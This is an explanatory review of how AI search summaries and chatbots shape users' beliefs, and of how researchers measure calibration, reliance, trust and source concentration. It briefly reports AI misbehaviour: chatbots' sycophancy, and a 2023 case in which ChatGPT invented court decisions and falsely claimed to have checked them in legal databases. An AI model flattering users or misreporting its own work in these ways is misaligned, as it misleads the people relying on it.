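# How reliance on AI answers can distort belief, and how the epistemic health of users is measured

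## AI systems as go-betweens, and what makes belief formation unhealthy

An AI information intermediary is an AI system that stands between a person and sources of information, answering questions in its own words. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its ordinary search results, are one example, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini are another. People consult them about symptoms, elections, mortgages and lawn care. What people then believe depends on which sources the system uses, how faithfully it restates them and how much they trust the answer. With a chatbot, it also depends on what the user has already typed. Researchers study these influences by auditing the answers and by running experiments on people who read them.

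An ordinary search engine returns a ranked list of pages. The ranking was never neutral, since Google picked the candidates and their order, but users still chose what to read and whom to trust (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*). A synthesised answer, a single text that an AI system writes from several sources or from its training, takes over much of that choice too. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) calls this a shift from navigation to synthesis. The shift matters most where sources disagree. Someone who opens two contradictory pages from a list will notice the contradiction, but someone who reads a synthesised answer will see it only if the system includes it. Many people never opened the second page, though, so a good summary of several pages may well be better than a hasty reading of one.

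### One query, step by step

A language model, the program that does the writing, learns from a huge body of text to predict which words come next. Its knowledge is fixed when training ends and may be wrong or out of date. The model also cannot point to the passage that supports a given sentence. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy as retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents and then writes an answer from them.

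Google's guide for website owners gives the example of the query "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds". The system searches an index of web pages that Google has already built. Besides looking up the user's words, it generates several related searches, including "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals", and runs them at the same time. These searches already shape the answer, because a search for herbicides finds different pages from a search for ways to avoid them.

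The searches can return more text than the model will receive, so the system next selects from the results. A typical pipeline of the kind that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes removes duplicates, tries to cover different aspects of the question and prefers recent or specialist sources. A page that matches the query well can still be dropped at this stage. The model then writes its text from the question and the remaining passages, and the system attaches links to pages meant to support it. Those pages may not support the text, because even when the model receives the right passage, it can write a sentence that goes beyond it.

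Errors early in this chain are hard to detect from the final answer. Tang and colleagues observe that a badly rewritten query, or a decision to retrieve too little, still produces an answer, but a weaker one that doesn't show where the loss occurred. The gardener cannot tell from a fluent paragraph about herbicides that the search for chemical-free methods found little. Newer "agentic" systems add another unknown because the model determines as it runs whether to search, what to search for and how often, whereas engineers fixed the order of the steps in advance in older designs.

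A chatbot may run the same pipeline, but its text also reflects earlier parts of the dialogue, as the philosopher P.D. Magnus points out in *On trusting chatbots* (2025). If the gardener has mentioned that she hates chemicals and that her neighbours swear by vinegar, both remarks can shape the reply. They can also shape the search. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) reviews work on conversational search in which the query the system runs differs materially from what the user typed. Using the earlier dialogue is convenient because the user doesn't have to repeat herself, but it also creates an opportunity for sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or validate the user when the evidence does not warrant it. The distinction between search summaries and chatbots is also becoming less clear. In July 2026 Google's chief executive, Pichai, announced in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026)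 that the company had combined AI Overviews and AI Mode, its conversational form of search, into one experience.

### How far AI Overviews reach

Google reported that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in May 2026 and AI Mode more than 1 billion (Pichai, *I/O 2026*, 2026). The Gemini chatbot app had reached 1 billion users by October, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). People choose to open a chatbot, whereas AI Overviews appear without being requested. Users cannot turn the feature off, according to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, though after each search they can select a filter that shows only links.

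User counts are a poor guide to how often a search brings up a summary. Aral and colleagues ran the same 11,372 English-language queries on Google in 2024 and again in 2025, so changes in what people type could not explain changes in the results. AI Overviews were available in 7 countries in 2024 and appeared in 229 of 243 in 2025, though France, Turkey, Iran, China and Cuba still had none. In the United States, the share of queries with an AI Overview rose from 42% to 67%. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 searches from Google's lists of trending US queries, and an AI Overview appeared for only 13.7% of them.

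Most of the difference between these numbers comes from what the two teams searched for. Two thirds of the queries in the earlier study were questions (7,560 of 11,372), and most of the set came from research collections such as Google's Natural Questions and Quora's question pairs. The later study used trending searches, of which 51% concerned sports, about two fifths were exactly two words long, and only 4,198, under 8%, opened with a question word. An AI Overview appeared for 64.7% of those questions and for 9.5% of the other trending searches. Applying these two rates to the earlier study's mix of questions and other queries raises the later study's overall figure from 13.7% to about 46%, so phrasing alone accounts for roughly three fifths of the gap. Topic and length probably explain much of the rest. Among trending searches that were not questions, an AI Overview appeared for 3.4% of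 those with two words and 38.7% of those with six or more. The teams also used different tools and searched about half a year apart.

The 67% and 13.7% figures come from sets of queries that don't mirror what people type in a normal day, so neither is the share of all Google searches that bring up an AI Overview. The breakdown by type of query is more useful than the totals. AI Overviews usually appear for questions that ask "how" (84.3%) or "why" (73.4%), but seldom for a search like the name of a football team.

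The rate also varies by subject, and Google does not publish its criteria. In the trending sample, it was 7.5% for politics and 26.6% for health. Aral and colleagues found that the rate for Covid queries rose from 1% in 2024 to 66% in 2025, and they connect the jump to the change of administration in Washington. The timing fits, but the Covid group had only 74 queries, and comparing search results cannot show why Google made the change.

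### Epistemic health and the ways it fails

*Epistemic health, epistemic immunity and epistemic inoculation* defines epistemic health as a measure of how well a person, community or nation functions with regard to epistemic goods, such as having true beliefs and tending to make reliable inferences. For one person reading AI answers, this means how well their beliefs, confidence and checking habits track the evidence. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes healthy judgement as a loop in which people check claims against evidence, run into counterexamples and keep their conclusions open to revision. Belief formation is pathological when it makes beliefs stronger or more extreme without better evidence and resists correction.

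To say that a belief has grown stronger than the evidence allows, one needs a standard for how far it ought to have moved. Bayes' rule supplies one. For a claim *H* and a piece of evidence *E*, the rule in odds form is

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The left side is the odds on the claim after seeing the evidence. The right side is the odds before seeing it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing this evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

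Suppose the gardener puts the odds that vinegar will permanently rid her lawn of weeds at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. She asks a chatbot, and it says yes. If the chatbot says yes three times as often when the claim is true as when it is false, her odds should rise to 3 to 4, or 43%. She rewords the question and gets a second yes. If this came from an independent source of the same quality, she could multiply by three again to get 9 to 4, or 69%. But the chatbot may be drawing on the same pages or following its earlier reply, in which case it would have repeated itself whether or not vinegar works. The second yes would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, and she should stay at 43%. If she moves to 69% anyway, no evidence supports the extra 26 points. A third yes, counted the same way, would take her to 87%.

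This standard helps to separate several conditions that people confuse in everyday speech. A false belief can come from a faultless process, as when a careful reader believes a misprint in a trustworthy gardening manual. An overconfident belief, like the gardener's 69%, is firmer than the evidence warrants, but it may well be true. A belief closed to correction has stopped responding to evidence against it. For example, the gardener's odds might stay the same even after the weeds come back and a botanist explains why. The philosopher Mona Simion treats resistance to easily available evidence as a form of epistemic malfunctioning, which places the fault in how the person handles evidence rather than in a lack of it.

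A clinical delusion is a fixed belief that withstands clear contrary evidence and that the person's culture or religion does not explain. Clinicians also consider the person's distress and ability to function. Delusions are the severe end of pathological belief formation, and a stubborn belief about vinegar is much less severe, as are most of the changes in belief that experimenters measure.

A true belief can fall short of knowledge if the process that produced it could easily have led to a false one. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard (2026) illustrates this in *Generative AI is untrustworthy* with a lottery ticket. Someone who concludes from the long odds alone that their ticket has lost will almost always be right, but they do not know that it has lost, because a few balls could easily have fallen differently. Someone who reads the result in a respected newspaper does know. Pritchard calls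 an outcome safe when it could not easily have failed to occur, and reliable when it has a high success rate. A parachute is reliable but unsafe if it opens 99 times in 100 and nearly jams each time. He thinks generative AI is similar, in that it is generally accurate but so prone to sudden fabrication that simply trusting it does not yield knowledge, even when the answer is correct. A user who checks the answer against independent support can still gain knowledge from it.

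However, how easily a system goes wrong is an empirical question, and the answer will differ between a chatbot working from memory and one that quotes a page it has just fetched. The lottery case also shows that someone can lack knowledge in Pritchard's sense and still be in good epistemic health. A ticket holder whose confidence of having lost exactly matches the odds is well calibrated, meaning that how sure they are fits how often they would be right. A plainer reason to care about process is that bad habits can carry over to other questions. The gardener who counts one chatbot's yes three times, and happens to be right about vinegar, is likely to count the same way when she asks whether she can stop taking a medicine.

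### A chatbot as a witness

The likelihood ratio of three was an assumption, but a real reader has to judge how strongly an answer from this source counts as evidence. Magnus argues that most of the usual ways of judging this don't work for chatbots. People who take a witness's word presume that the witness is competent and sincere. A chatbot, he holds, has no beliefs in the usual sense, so it can be neither sincere nor insincere. Its reader is like someone who reads a stranger's claim online, and Magnus goes through five methods people use to judge such claims.

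Readers can ask whether the source is an authority. Magnus thinks a chatbot cannot be one, because it has a model of how people talk about the world but no independent connection to the world. Readers can also look for the style of an expert. This works with humans because people who write fluently about physics have usually learned some physics, but a chatbot writes fluently regardless of expertise. Finally, readers can check whether the content is plausible. This lets them reject absurd claims, but a plausible claim gives them little reason to believe it when the source does not distinguish assertion from guesswork.

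Readers can also test a source on a subject they already know. This works for ordinary sources because it would be a coincidence if their reliability ended just where the reader's knowledge did. With a chatbot, a good answer on a familiar subject is little indication of how it will answer on an unfamiliar one. When Magnus asked ChatGPT 3.5 about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a label from a handful of philosophy papers, it replied that it had no information. When he started with inductive risk, a related and much-discussed topic, its answer could be pretty good, but the several paragraphs it then produced on the thesis were often terrible. In one exchange it gave Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis as the second and third namesakes, instead of Rudner and Douglas. The remaining method is to consult several sources, but asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than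 asking once.

Magnus's examples date from 2023, and some are weaker now that chatbots can retrieve documents. That year, a judge fined two lawyers for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. ChatGPT's replies to one of them included a claim that it had double-checked the cases in legal databases, which it could not access. A system that retrieves documents can consult such databases and give readers links to open. Fluent style is still a poor guide to reliability, and a chatbot's answers still vary with the earlier conversation.

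Magnus's verdict on authority is also open to dispute. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reports the contrary view of Hauswald, who holds that an AI system can fill the role of an authority because its users know less than it does, cannot see how it works and defer to it, much as laypeople defer to human experts. The disagreement is about whether an authority has to believe what it asserts. People often rely on sources that have no beliefs, and Magnus himself believes an online shop's website when it lists a product as out of stock. A chatbot's user, however, lacks a way to tell good answers from bad ones. Error rates vary with the topic, the wording and the version of the system, so even a reader who knows the average accuracy does not know how far to trust a particular answer. Google advises users to check important information in more than one place, but Magnus expects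 that people who come to rely on chatbots will often not do so.

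## How epistemic health is measured

No single number describes epistemic health. Researchers measure its parts separately, and an AI answer can improve one part while damaging another.

### Accuracy and calibration

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of questions that a person answers correctly. It requires questions with known answers, and it doesn't measure how sure people are. A gardener who gets seven of ten questions about weeds right has the same accuracy whether she was guessing or certain. Her certainty matters because people have little reason to check what they feel sure of.

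To bring confidence in, researchers ask people to put a probability on each answer. The simplest summary of calibration compares those probabilities with how often the answers are right:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \text{mean confidence} - \text{share correct}$$

A positive result means that people are more confident than their accuracy justifies. Because the result is an average, errors in opposite directions can cancel out. For example, someone who is overconfident about medicine and equally underconfident about gardening scores zero.

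The Brier score looks at each answer separately:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Here *N* is the number of answers, *c* is the person's confidence in an answer, from 0 to 1, and *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) gives some reference points: a perfect score is 0, putting 50% on everything scores 0.25, and complete certainty in answers that are all wrong scores 1.

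Suppose a user answers 100 true-or-false health questions, is 60% sure of every answer and gets 60 right. Each right answer contributes (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and each wrong one contributes 0.6² = 0.36, so the user's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. The user then reads AI summaries on the same topics, becomes 90% sure of every answer and gets 70 right. The score is now 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points, but the score worsened slightly because overconfidence rose from zero to 20 points.

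When confidence is the same for every answer, the score is the sum of two terms, *p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)², where *p* is the share of answers that are correct and *c* is the user's confidence. Better accuracy cut the first term from 0.24 to 0.21, but overconfidence raised the second from 0 to 0.04. Whether the summaries did harm depends on what the user does next. In a quiz, ten more right answers are a pure gain. For someone deciding whether to see a doctor, 30 wrong answers believed with 90% confidence may well be worse than 40 believed with 60% confidence, since a person who is only 60% sure still has a reason to ask the doctor.

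The Brier score also improves when people are surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones, as *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) explains in a study of language models' own confidence. A user who is 70% sure of every answer and right 70% of the time scores 0.21. Another user, who is 90% sure of half the answers and 50% sure of the rest, and is right at those rates, scores a better 0.17. Both users have 70% accuracy and no overconfidence, but the second has a much better idea of which answers to check.

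Experiments on calibration, or how accurately people judge their own performance, have found that AI users overestimate their scores in some cases and underestimate them in others. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. According to WBUR (2026), they scored about three points higher than people without AI but overestimated their own scores by about four. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted how they would do on a final test, and on average every group predicted too low, by 0.93 items in the group without AI and 0.53 in the group with unaided access to it. The differences among the five groups were not statistically significant.

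*Designing Against Deskilling* also measured whether people were surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones. The statistic is the chance that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Confidence assigned at random would give 0.5. The result was 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with it, again not a significant difference. The statistic can't be calculated for people who got everything right or everything wrong, so on this short test it covered only 401 of the 704 participants.

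### Discernment, belief strength and inventories

A reader's accuracy on a test depends on the test's mix of true and false claims. A credulous reader might accept 90% of true claims and 80% of false ones, while a wary reader accepts 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones. On a test with 90 true claims and 10 false ones, the credulous reader gets 83 right and the wary reader gets 62. Measures of discernment, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, correct for this. A common one subtracts belief in false claims from belief in true claims, which gives the credulous reader 10 points and the wary reader 40.

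Discernment, the difference between belief in true claims and belief in false ones, is especially useful for judging warnings about AI errors. If a warning lowers belief in true and false claims by 20 points each, people believe false claims less but are no better at telling them from true ones. The same warning would look successful in a test that used only false claims.

Belief strength is how firmly a person holds a claim. Researchers typically ask people to rate it from 0 to 100 before and after they read something. A rise can be justified, as the gardener's rise from 20% to 43% was. To judge whether a change is harmful, researchers therefore also need to know whether the claim is true or estimate how far the evidence should have moved the person.

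Equal steps on a percentage scale of confidence don't represent equal amounts of evidence. A 10-point rise from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5, whereas a 6-point rise from 90% to 96% multiplies them by about 2.7. Detecting resistance to correction also takes more than two ratings, because the person must rate the claim again after seeing good evidence against it.

Inventories of conspiracy or delusional belief measure how far people hold a fixed list of beliefs. In the Generic Conspiracist Beliefs Scale, people rate broad claims, such as that secret groups control world events. The Peters Delusions Inventory covers unusual beliefs and experiences in the general population. People who report one also rate how much it distresses them, how often they think about it and how convinced they are. These ratings help distinguish people who suffer from an odd belief from those who hold the same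 belief without suffering.

Such inventories screen for tendencies and cannot diagnose anyone. They can also miss beliefs that a chatbot helped to create. For example, they may have no item that fits someone who has become sure, over weeks of conversation, that they have overturned modern physics. A person who scores high after heavy chatbot use could have scored just as high before it, so a single score is weak evidence about the cause.

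### Whether people follow the right advice

A person relies on AI appropriately when they follow correct advice and resist wrong advice. Experimenters usually test this in two steps: participants answer a question, see the AI's advice and then answer again. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that the initial answer is essential. Without it, nobody can tell whether a participant took a correct answer from the AI or already had it. They therefore count only the cases in which the initial answer and the advice differ, and calculate two ratios:

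$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{times a wrong user adopts correct advice}}{\text{times a wrong user receives correct advice}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{times a right user resists wrong advice}}{\text{times a right user receives wrong advice}}$$

Both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each.

How often a user agrees with an AI doesn't show whether relying on it has made their beliefs more accurate. Suppose Anna and Ben start with identical answers to 100 true-or-false questions. They agree with the AI on 70, are wrong where the AI is right on 20, and are right where the AI is wrong on 10. Each then changes ten answers to match the AI, but Anna corrects ten mistakes while Ben gives up his ten right answers. Both now agree with the AI on 80 questions, though Anna has ten more correct answers than before and Ben has ten fewer.

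| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that match the AI | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Answers changed after a disagreement | 10 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 of 20 (50%) | 0 of 20 (0%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 10 of 10 (100%) | 0 of 10 (0%) |

Anna ends with 20 more right answers than Ben, but they score the same on the top two rows, which show the agreement fraction and the switch fraction as defined in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found each fraction in eight of them. For numerical estimates, some researchers use the "weight of advice", which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how far people shift towards the AI's answer. Like the two fractions, it doesn't measure whether people end up with the right answer, since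 they can shift towards a wrong number.

The two ratios are easy to misread on their own. Schemmer and colleagues analysed data from 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with AI advice that was wrong half the time by design. People who received advice without explanations adopted correct advice 29.59% of the time and resisted wrong advice 71.87% of the time. They therefore switched to wrong advice 28.13% of the time, nearly as often as to correct advice, and seem to have mostly kept their initial answers whatever the AI advised. Schemmer and colleagues instead take the 71.87% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice to a high degree.

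*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) applies these measures to advice from language models and combines the two by dividing the rate of switching to correct advice by the rate of switching to wrong advice. A ratio of 1 means people can't tell correct advice from wrong advice. The ratio for the hotel reviews was 1.05. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict, people adopted correct advice 38.87% of the time and resisted wrong advice 69.45% of the time, which raised the ratio to 1.27. However, the increase in adopting correct advice only just reached statistical significance.

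Overall scores can also mislead, because if an AI is right more often than not, people can improve their score simply by following it more. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised an appropriate-reliance score by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people's willingness to follow the AI rose about as much when it was wrong as when it was right, and they overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them.

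The ratios leave out every case in which the AI confirms what the user already thought, and this omission matters a great deal for agreeable chatbots. If a user is 60% sure of a false claim and becomes 90% sure after a chatbot endorses it, neither ratio changes, because the user's answer stays the same. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these cases because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. That makes sense for their purpose, but a study of sycophancy also has to measure confidence.

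The usual experiments also differ from ordinary use. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, and many of the tasks had little to do with their expertise. Someone who reads a search summary doesn't write down an answer first, as participants in these experiments do, and writing one down may make people more attached to it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer, in which case the ratios can't be calculated.

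### Intellectual humility

Other measures assess traits that might protect people. Intellectual humility is the recognition that one's knowledge is limited and could be wrong, and researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate themselves. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (June 2026), Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues reported a study of 99 students at a Polish university, who rated nine statements from 1 to 5, including "My views on health may turn out to be incorrect". The team had adapted the statements from established humility scales.

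Each student then read one of three dialogues, all written by GPT-4, in which an AI assistant advised a user about exercise and mental health. One was accurate, and one was moderately false, with plausible but unsupported claims such as that exercise "detoxifies the brain". The third was strongly false and relied on invented science, such as the claim that electromagnetic fields from muscles realign neural pathways. On a credibility scale from 1 to 7, the students rated the accurate dialogue 5.30 on average, the moderately false one 3.73 and the strongly false one 3.36. The difference between the ratings of the two false dialogues was not statistically significant.

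Humbler students found the false dialogues less credible. The correlation between humility and credibility was −0.39 for the moderately false dialogue and −0.46 for the strongly false one. It was only −0.04 for the accurate dialogue, so humbler students did not seem to be more sceptical of everything. Humility was also unrelated to whether students recognised that an AI was involved, and those who recognised it found the dialogues no less credible than those who did not.

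We would expect this pattern if humility improves discernment, but the evidence is thin. Only 33 students read each dialogue, and the correlations for the accurate and strongly false dialogues did not differ significantly (p = .074). Pooling the two false dialogues did produce a significant difference (p = .002), which Rządeczka and colleagues call suggestive rather than conclusive. They also did not measure health literacy, and students who know more biology may be both humbler and harder to fool. Because each student read only one dialogue, discernment scores cannot be calculated for individual students.

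More than 70% of students chose the highest option on two of the scale's statements, both about being open to new information or evidence. Those statements therefore hardly distinguish one student from another, which is a common problem with self-ratings. Yet about 60% of the students preferred health sources that confirm their existing beliefs. Openness can also be a disadvantage, because someone who readily accepts that their views could be wrong might give up a correct one when a chatbot confidently contradicts it.

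### Checking behaviour

Researchers can measure how often people check AI answers by recording whether they open a cited page or run another search, or by asking them about their habits. People can misjudge how they use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants expected to use AI on 33% of a set of simple tasks, but the actual rate was 47%. That result is about use rather than checking, but it is a good reason to prefer recorded behavior to self-reports.

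Lau, Low and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, developed a 13-item questionnaire on three tendencies: verifying AI output, wanting to understand how AI works and reflecting on the wider effects of using it. They then compared questionnaire scores with performance on a task in which participants judged whether a chatbot's statements were correct or answered "unsure". Some statements came with a working link to a relevant page, while others had a broken link, an irrelevant one or none.

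People with higher scores judged the statements more accurately, but the score explained only 6% of the variation in accuracy and 2% of the variation in how often people reported checking. The relation was clearest where the chatbot had supplied no usable evidence. In those cases the score explained 8% of the variation in accuracy, compared with a non-significant 1% where a good link was available. Lau and colleagues infer that high scorers looked for evidence elsewhere, which would be a healthy habit, but the main evidence for this is the participants' own reports.

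Even a perfect record of clicks would be an incomplete measure of checking, because a person can open a page without reading it, or "check" one chatbot by asking another that draws on the same sources. More checking isn't always better, because nobody has time to verify every trivial answer. A more useful measure would show whether people check more when an answer is likely to be wrong or when a mistake would have serious consequences.

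### Why rated trust is a different thing

Many surveys measure how much people trust AI. Trust is an attitude towards the system, and reliance is what people do with its advice. Neither shows whether the resulting beliefs are true. Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, created a ten-item trust scale and tested it on 934 people. Three items concern capability, such as stable performance. Four concern warmth and social skill, including whether the tools "care about my well-being and health". In the other three, people rate whether they would trust the tools more if the tools explained how they work, explained their outputs or provided sources.

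None of the ten items tests a belief that the person took from an AI answer. The total trust score is also hard to interpret, because someone who insists on seeing sources will agree with the items about explanations and sources, which raises their score. Two people can therefore have the same total, one because they find the chatbot caring and capable and the other because they want evidence before believing it. When Lai and colleagues analysed the three groups of items together, higher scores on the items about explanations and sources were associated with less frequent use of AI.

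Asking people how truthful a model is comes closer to measuring epistemic health, but their answers are still opinions about the model. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026) uses an eight-item trust measure in which people rate their main model's truthfulness and other qualities from 0 to 10. A rating of 8 may be fair for one model and far too generous for another. Likewise, a rating of a particular answer, as on Li and Aral's credibility scale for AI search, reflects good judgement only if the answer deserves it.

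Trust predicts behaviour to some extent. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a scale of trust and willingness to believe the AI correlated at .425 with following its recommendations, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. But following a recommendation is only good if the recommendation is right, so we can't tell from this correlation whether more trusting participants were better or worse off.

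A single trust rating also hides how a person's trust varies with the situation. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false but plausible output from chatbots. One respondent reported trusting the information completely when a mistake would not matter, but only 70–80% when it had to be correct. Of the respondents who used chatbots, 49% said such errors had not changed their trust. That answer could have come from people who were complacent or from people who were sceptical from the start. To use trust as a measure of epistemic health, researchers would have to compare it with the system's accuracy on the questions each person asks.

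### Is there a validated instrument?

No validated instrument for measuring the epistemic health of AI users appears to exist. The most direct evidence is *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026), a review of 24 publications on measures for AI users. Verí sorted what the instruments cover into four domains. The two most relevant here are reliance and epistemic oversight, which includes checking claims and deciding how much confidence they deserve. No instrument covered all four domains, and in Verí's ratings none covered both oversight and reliance strongly. The search was targeted, not exhaustive, so it may have missed relevant instruments.

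The questionnaire by Lau and colleagues probably comes closest to measuring epistemic health. They checked that scores were stable over one and two weeks and tested the questionnaire against a fact-checking task. Few other questionnaires in this area have been checked in both ways. But it measures a tendency to think critically about AI, and its scores are only modestly related to accuracy, so it cannot replace a test of what people believe. *PAUSE* (2026) lists several validated scales of AI dependence and AI literacy, but a person can depend heavily on AI and still hold accurate beliefs, or know how AI works and rarely check its answers.

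Combining existing questionnaires would not solve the problem, because people's self-ratings can be almost unrelated to their performance. Verí pooled three studies that compared self-rated AI literacy with scores on an objective test and found a correlation of .055, with a 95% confidence interval from −.047 to .156. All three studies came from one research programme, so the exact figure may not hold elsewhere.

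Measuring the epistemic health of a population would be harder still. Researchers would need claims they know to be true or false, on subjects that people ask AI about. They would exaggerate the harm by choosing only questions that AI systems get wrong, or hide it by choosing only easy facts. Questions about future events could help, because nobody can look up the answer and researchers can check it later. Participants would also have to state their confidence, or researchers would miss changes such as a shift from 60% to 90% sure.

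The survey would have to be repeated with the same people, using new questions of similar difficulty, and include a comparison group. Suppose overconfidence rises over a year from 5 to 9 points among people who see AI summaries, and from 5 to 8 among similar people who don't. At most one of the four points can reasonably be attributed to the summaries. Finding such a comparison group is difficult because people who avoid AI differ from those who use it, and Google users cannot turn AI Overviews off. A browser extension could address this by hiding the summaries from a randomly chosen group.

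A general survey would be a poor way to find the most severe cases. If one user in 10,000 developed a delusion, a panel of 5,000 users would probably include no cases. Researchers would need clinical records or much larger samples.

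## Which sources AI answers draw on, and how concentrated they are

How well seven links support an answer depends on where the linked pages got their information, even though seven links look like better support than one.

Suppose the gardener puts the odds that vinegar will permanently clear her lawn at 1 to 4, or 20%. She then reads an AI answer that says it will and links to seven gardening sites. All seven repeat one report of a trial, and she would be twice as likely to see such a report if the claim were true as if it were false. The report should therefore double her odds to 1 to 2, or 33%. If she treats the seven pages as independent evidence, she doubles her odds seven times, which multiplies them by 2⁷ = 128 and brings them to 32 to 1, or 97%. If the pages drew on two independent reports of the same strength, she should double her odds twice, to 1 to 1, or 50%.

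She could make the same mistake with an ordinary list of results, but if she opened a few of those pages, she might notice the same trial, or even the same sentences, on each. A synthesised answer rewords everything, so she loses that clue unless she follows the links.

Tracing thousands of web pages back to their original reports is hard, so researchers usually measure source concentration, the degree to which a few websites supply most of what AI answers cite. This is an imperfect measure of how independent the sources are. Seven newspapers can print the same agency story, while PubMed Central, a US government archive of journal articles, counts as a single website although thousands of separate research teams wrote its articles. The audits below measure how varied the cited websites are, but none traced the pages to their origins, so they can't establish how independent the evidence is.

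### The Gini coefficient

The usual measure of concentration is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. For *n* websites that received $x_1, \dots, x_n$ citations, with a mean of $\bar{x}$, it is

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

The Gini coefficient is the average absolute difference between two sites' citation counts, divided by twice the mean count. It equals 0 when every site receives the same number of citations and approaches 1 when one site out of many receives nearly all of them.

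If four sites receive 1, 1, 1 and 7 citations, the mean is 2.5. The Gini formula compares each site with every site, including itself, in both orders, which makes 16 comparisons. The six comparisons between the largest site and a smaller one each give a difference of 6, and the other ten give 0. The differences add up to 36, and dividing by 2 × 16 × 2.5 = 80 gives a coefficient of 0.45.

The coefficient can mislead when used to compare AI engines. Four sites with one citation each score 0, and so do 4,000 sites with one citation each, although the second set is far more varied. The coefficient also tends to rise as researchers collect more answers. One answer that links once to Wikipedia and once to each of four other sites scores 0. Ten such answers, in which only Wikipedia recurs, together score 0.18. An engine that gives few links may therefore look less concentrated than one that gives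 many, and values from audits of different sizes are not comparable.

### How concentrated the citations are

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 real user questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The answers cited 26,266 different pages on 7,675 sites. The Gini coefficient for the four engines combined was 0.68. The 25 most cited sites received 23.8% of the citations, while 59.1% of the sites received only one citation each. Wikipedia received the most citations (3.6%), followed by PubMed Central (3.3%).

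| Engine | Gini coefficient | Pages cited per answer | Different sites cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.648 | 14.7 | 3,964 |
| Gemini | 0.595 | 7.3 | 2,369 |
| Perplexity | 0.563 | 7.9 | 1,750 |
| Copilot | 0.492 | 8.4 | 3,286 |

ChatGPT cited the most sites, although it also had the highest Gini coefficient, meaning its citations were the most unevenly spread across sites. Perplexity had a lower coefficient but cited fewer than half as many sites. For a user who wants to see a range of websites, the number of sites cited (last column) is a better guide than the Gini coefficient (first column).

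The audit did not include an ordinary search engine for comparison. For *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran 55,936 queries through six AI engines and through Google and Bing. All six AI engines had lower Gini coefficients than either ordinary search engine, meaning their sources were less concentrated. The difference was statistically significant against both Google and Bing for Gemini and Grok, but only against Google for ChatGPT. The differences for Copilot, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode were well within what chance could produce.

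The low values for Gemini and Grok also call for the most caution. Grok cited no website in 82% of its responses and Gemini in 38%, so part of their apparent evenness may come from how little they cite. Across the AI engines, an answer cited an average of 4.3 pages from 3.4 sites, compared with 10.3 pages from 7.3 sites on a page of ordinary search results. AI engines may therefore give users as a whole a slightly more even spread of websites while showing each user fewer sites per question. The number of sites per answer is what matters for the gardener, since she judges vinegar by the answer in front of her.

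In the trending searches that Xu and colleagues studied, citations in AI Overviews were also spread more evenly across sites than links on the same results pages. The five most cited sites received 20.0% of the citations, while the five most linked sites received 39.1% of the links.

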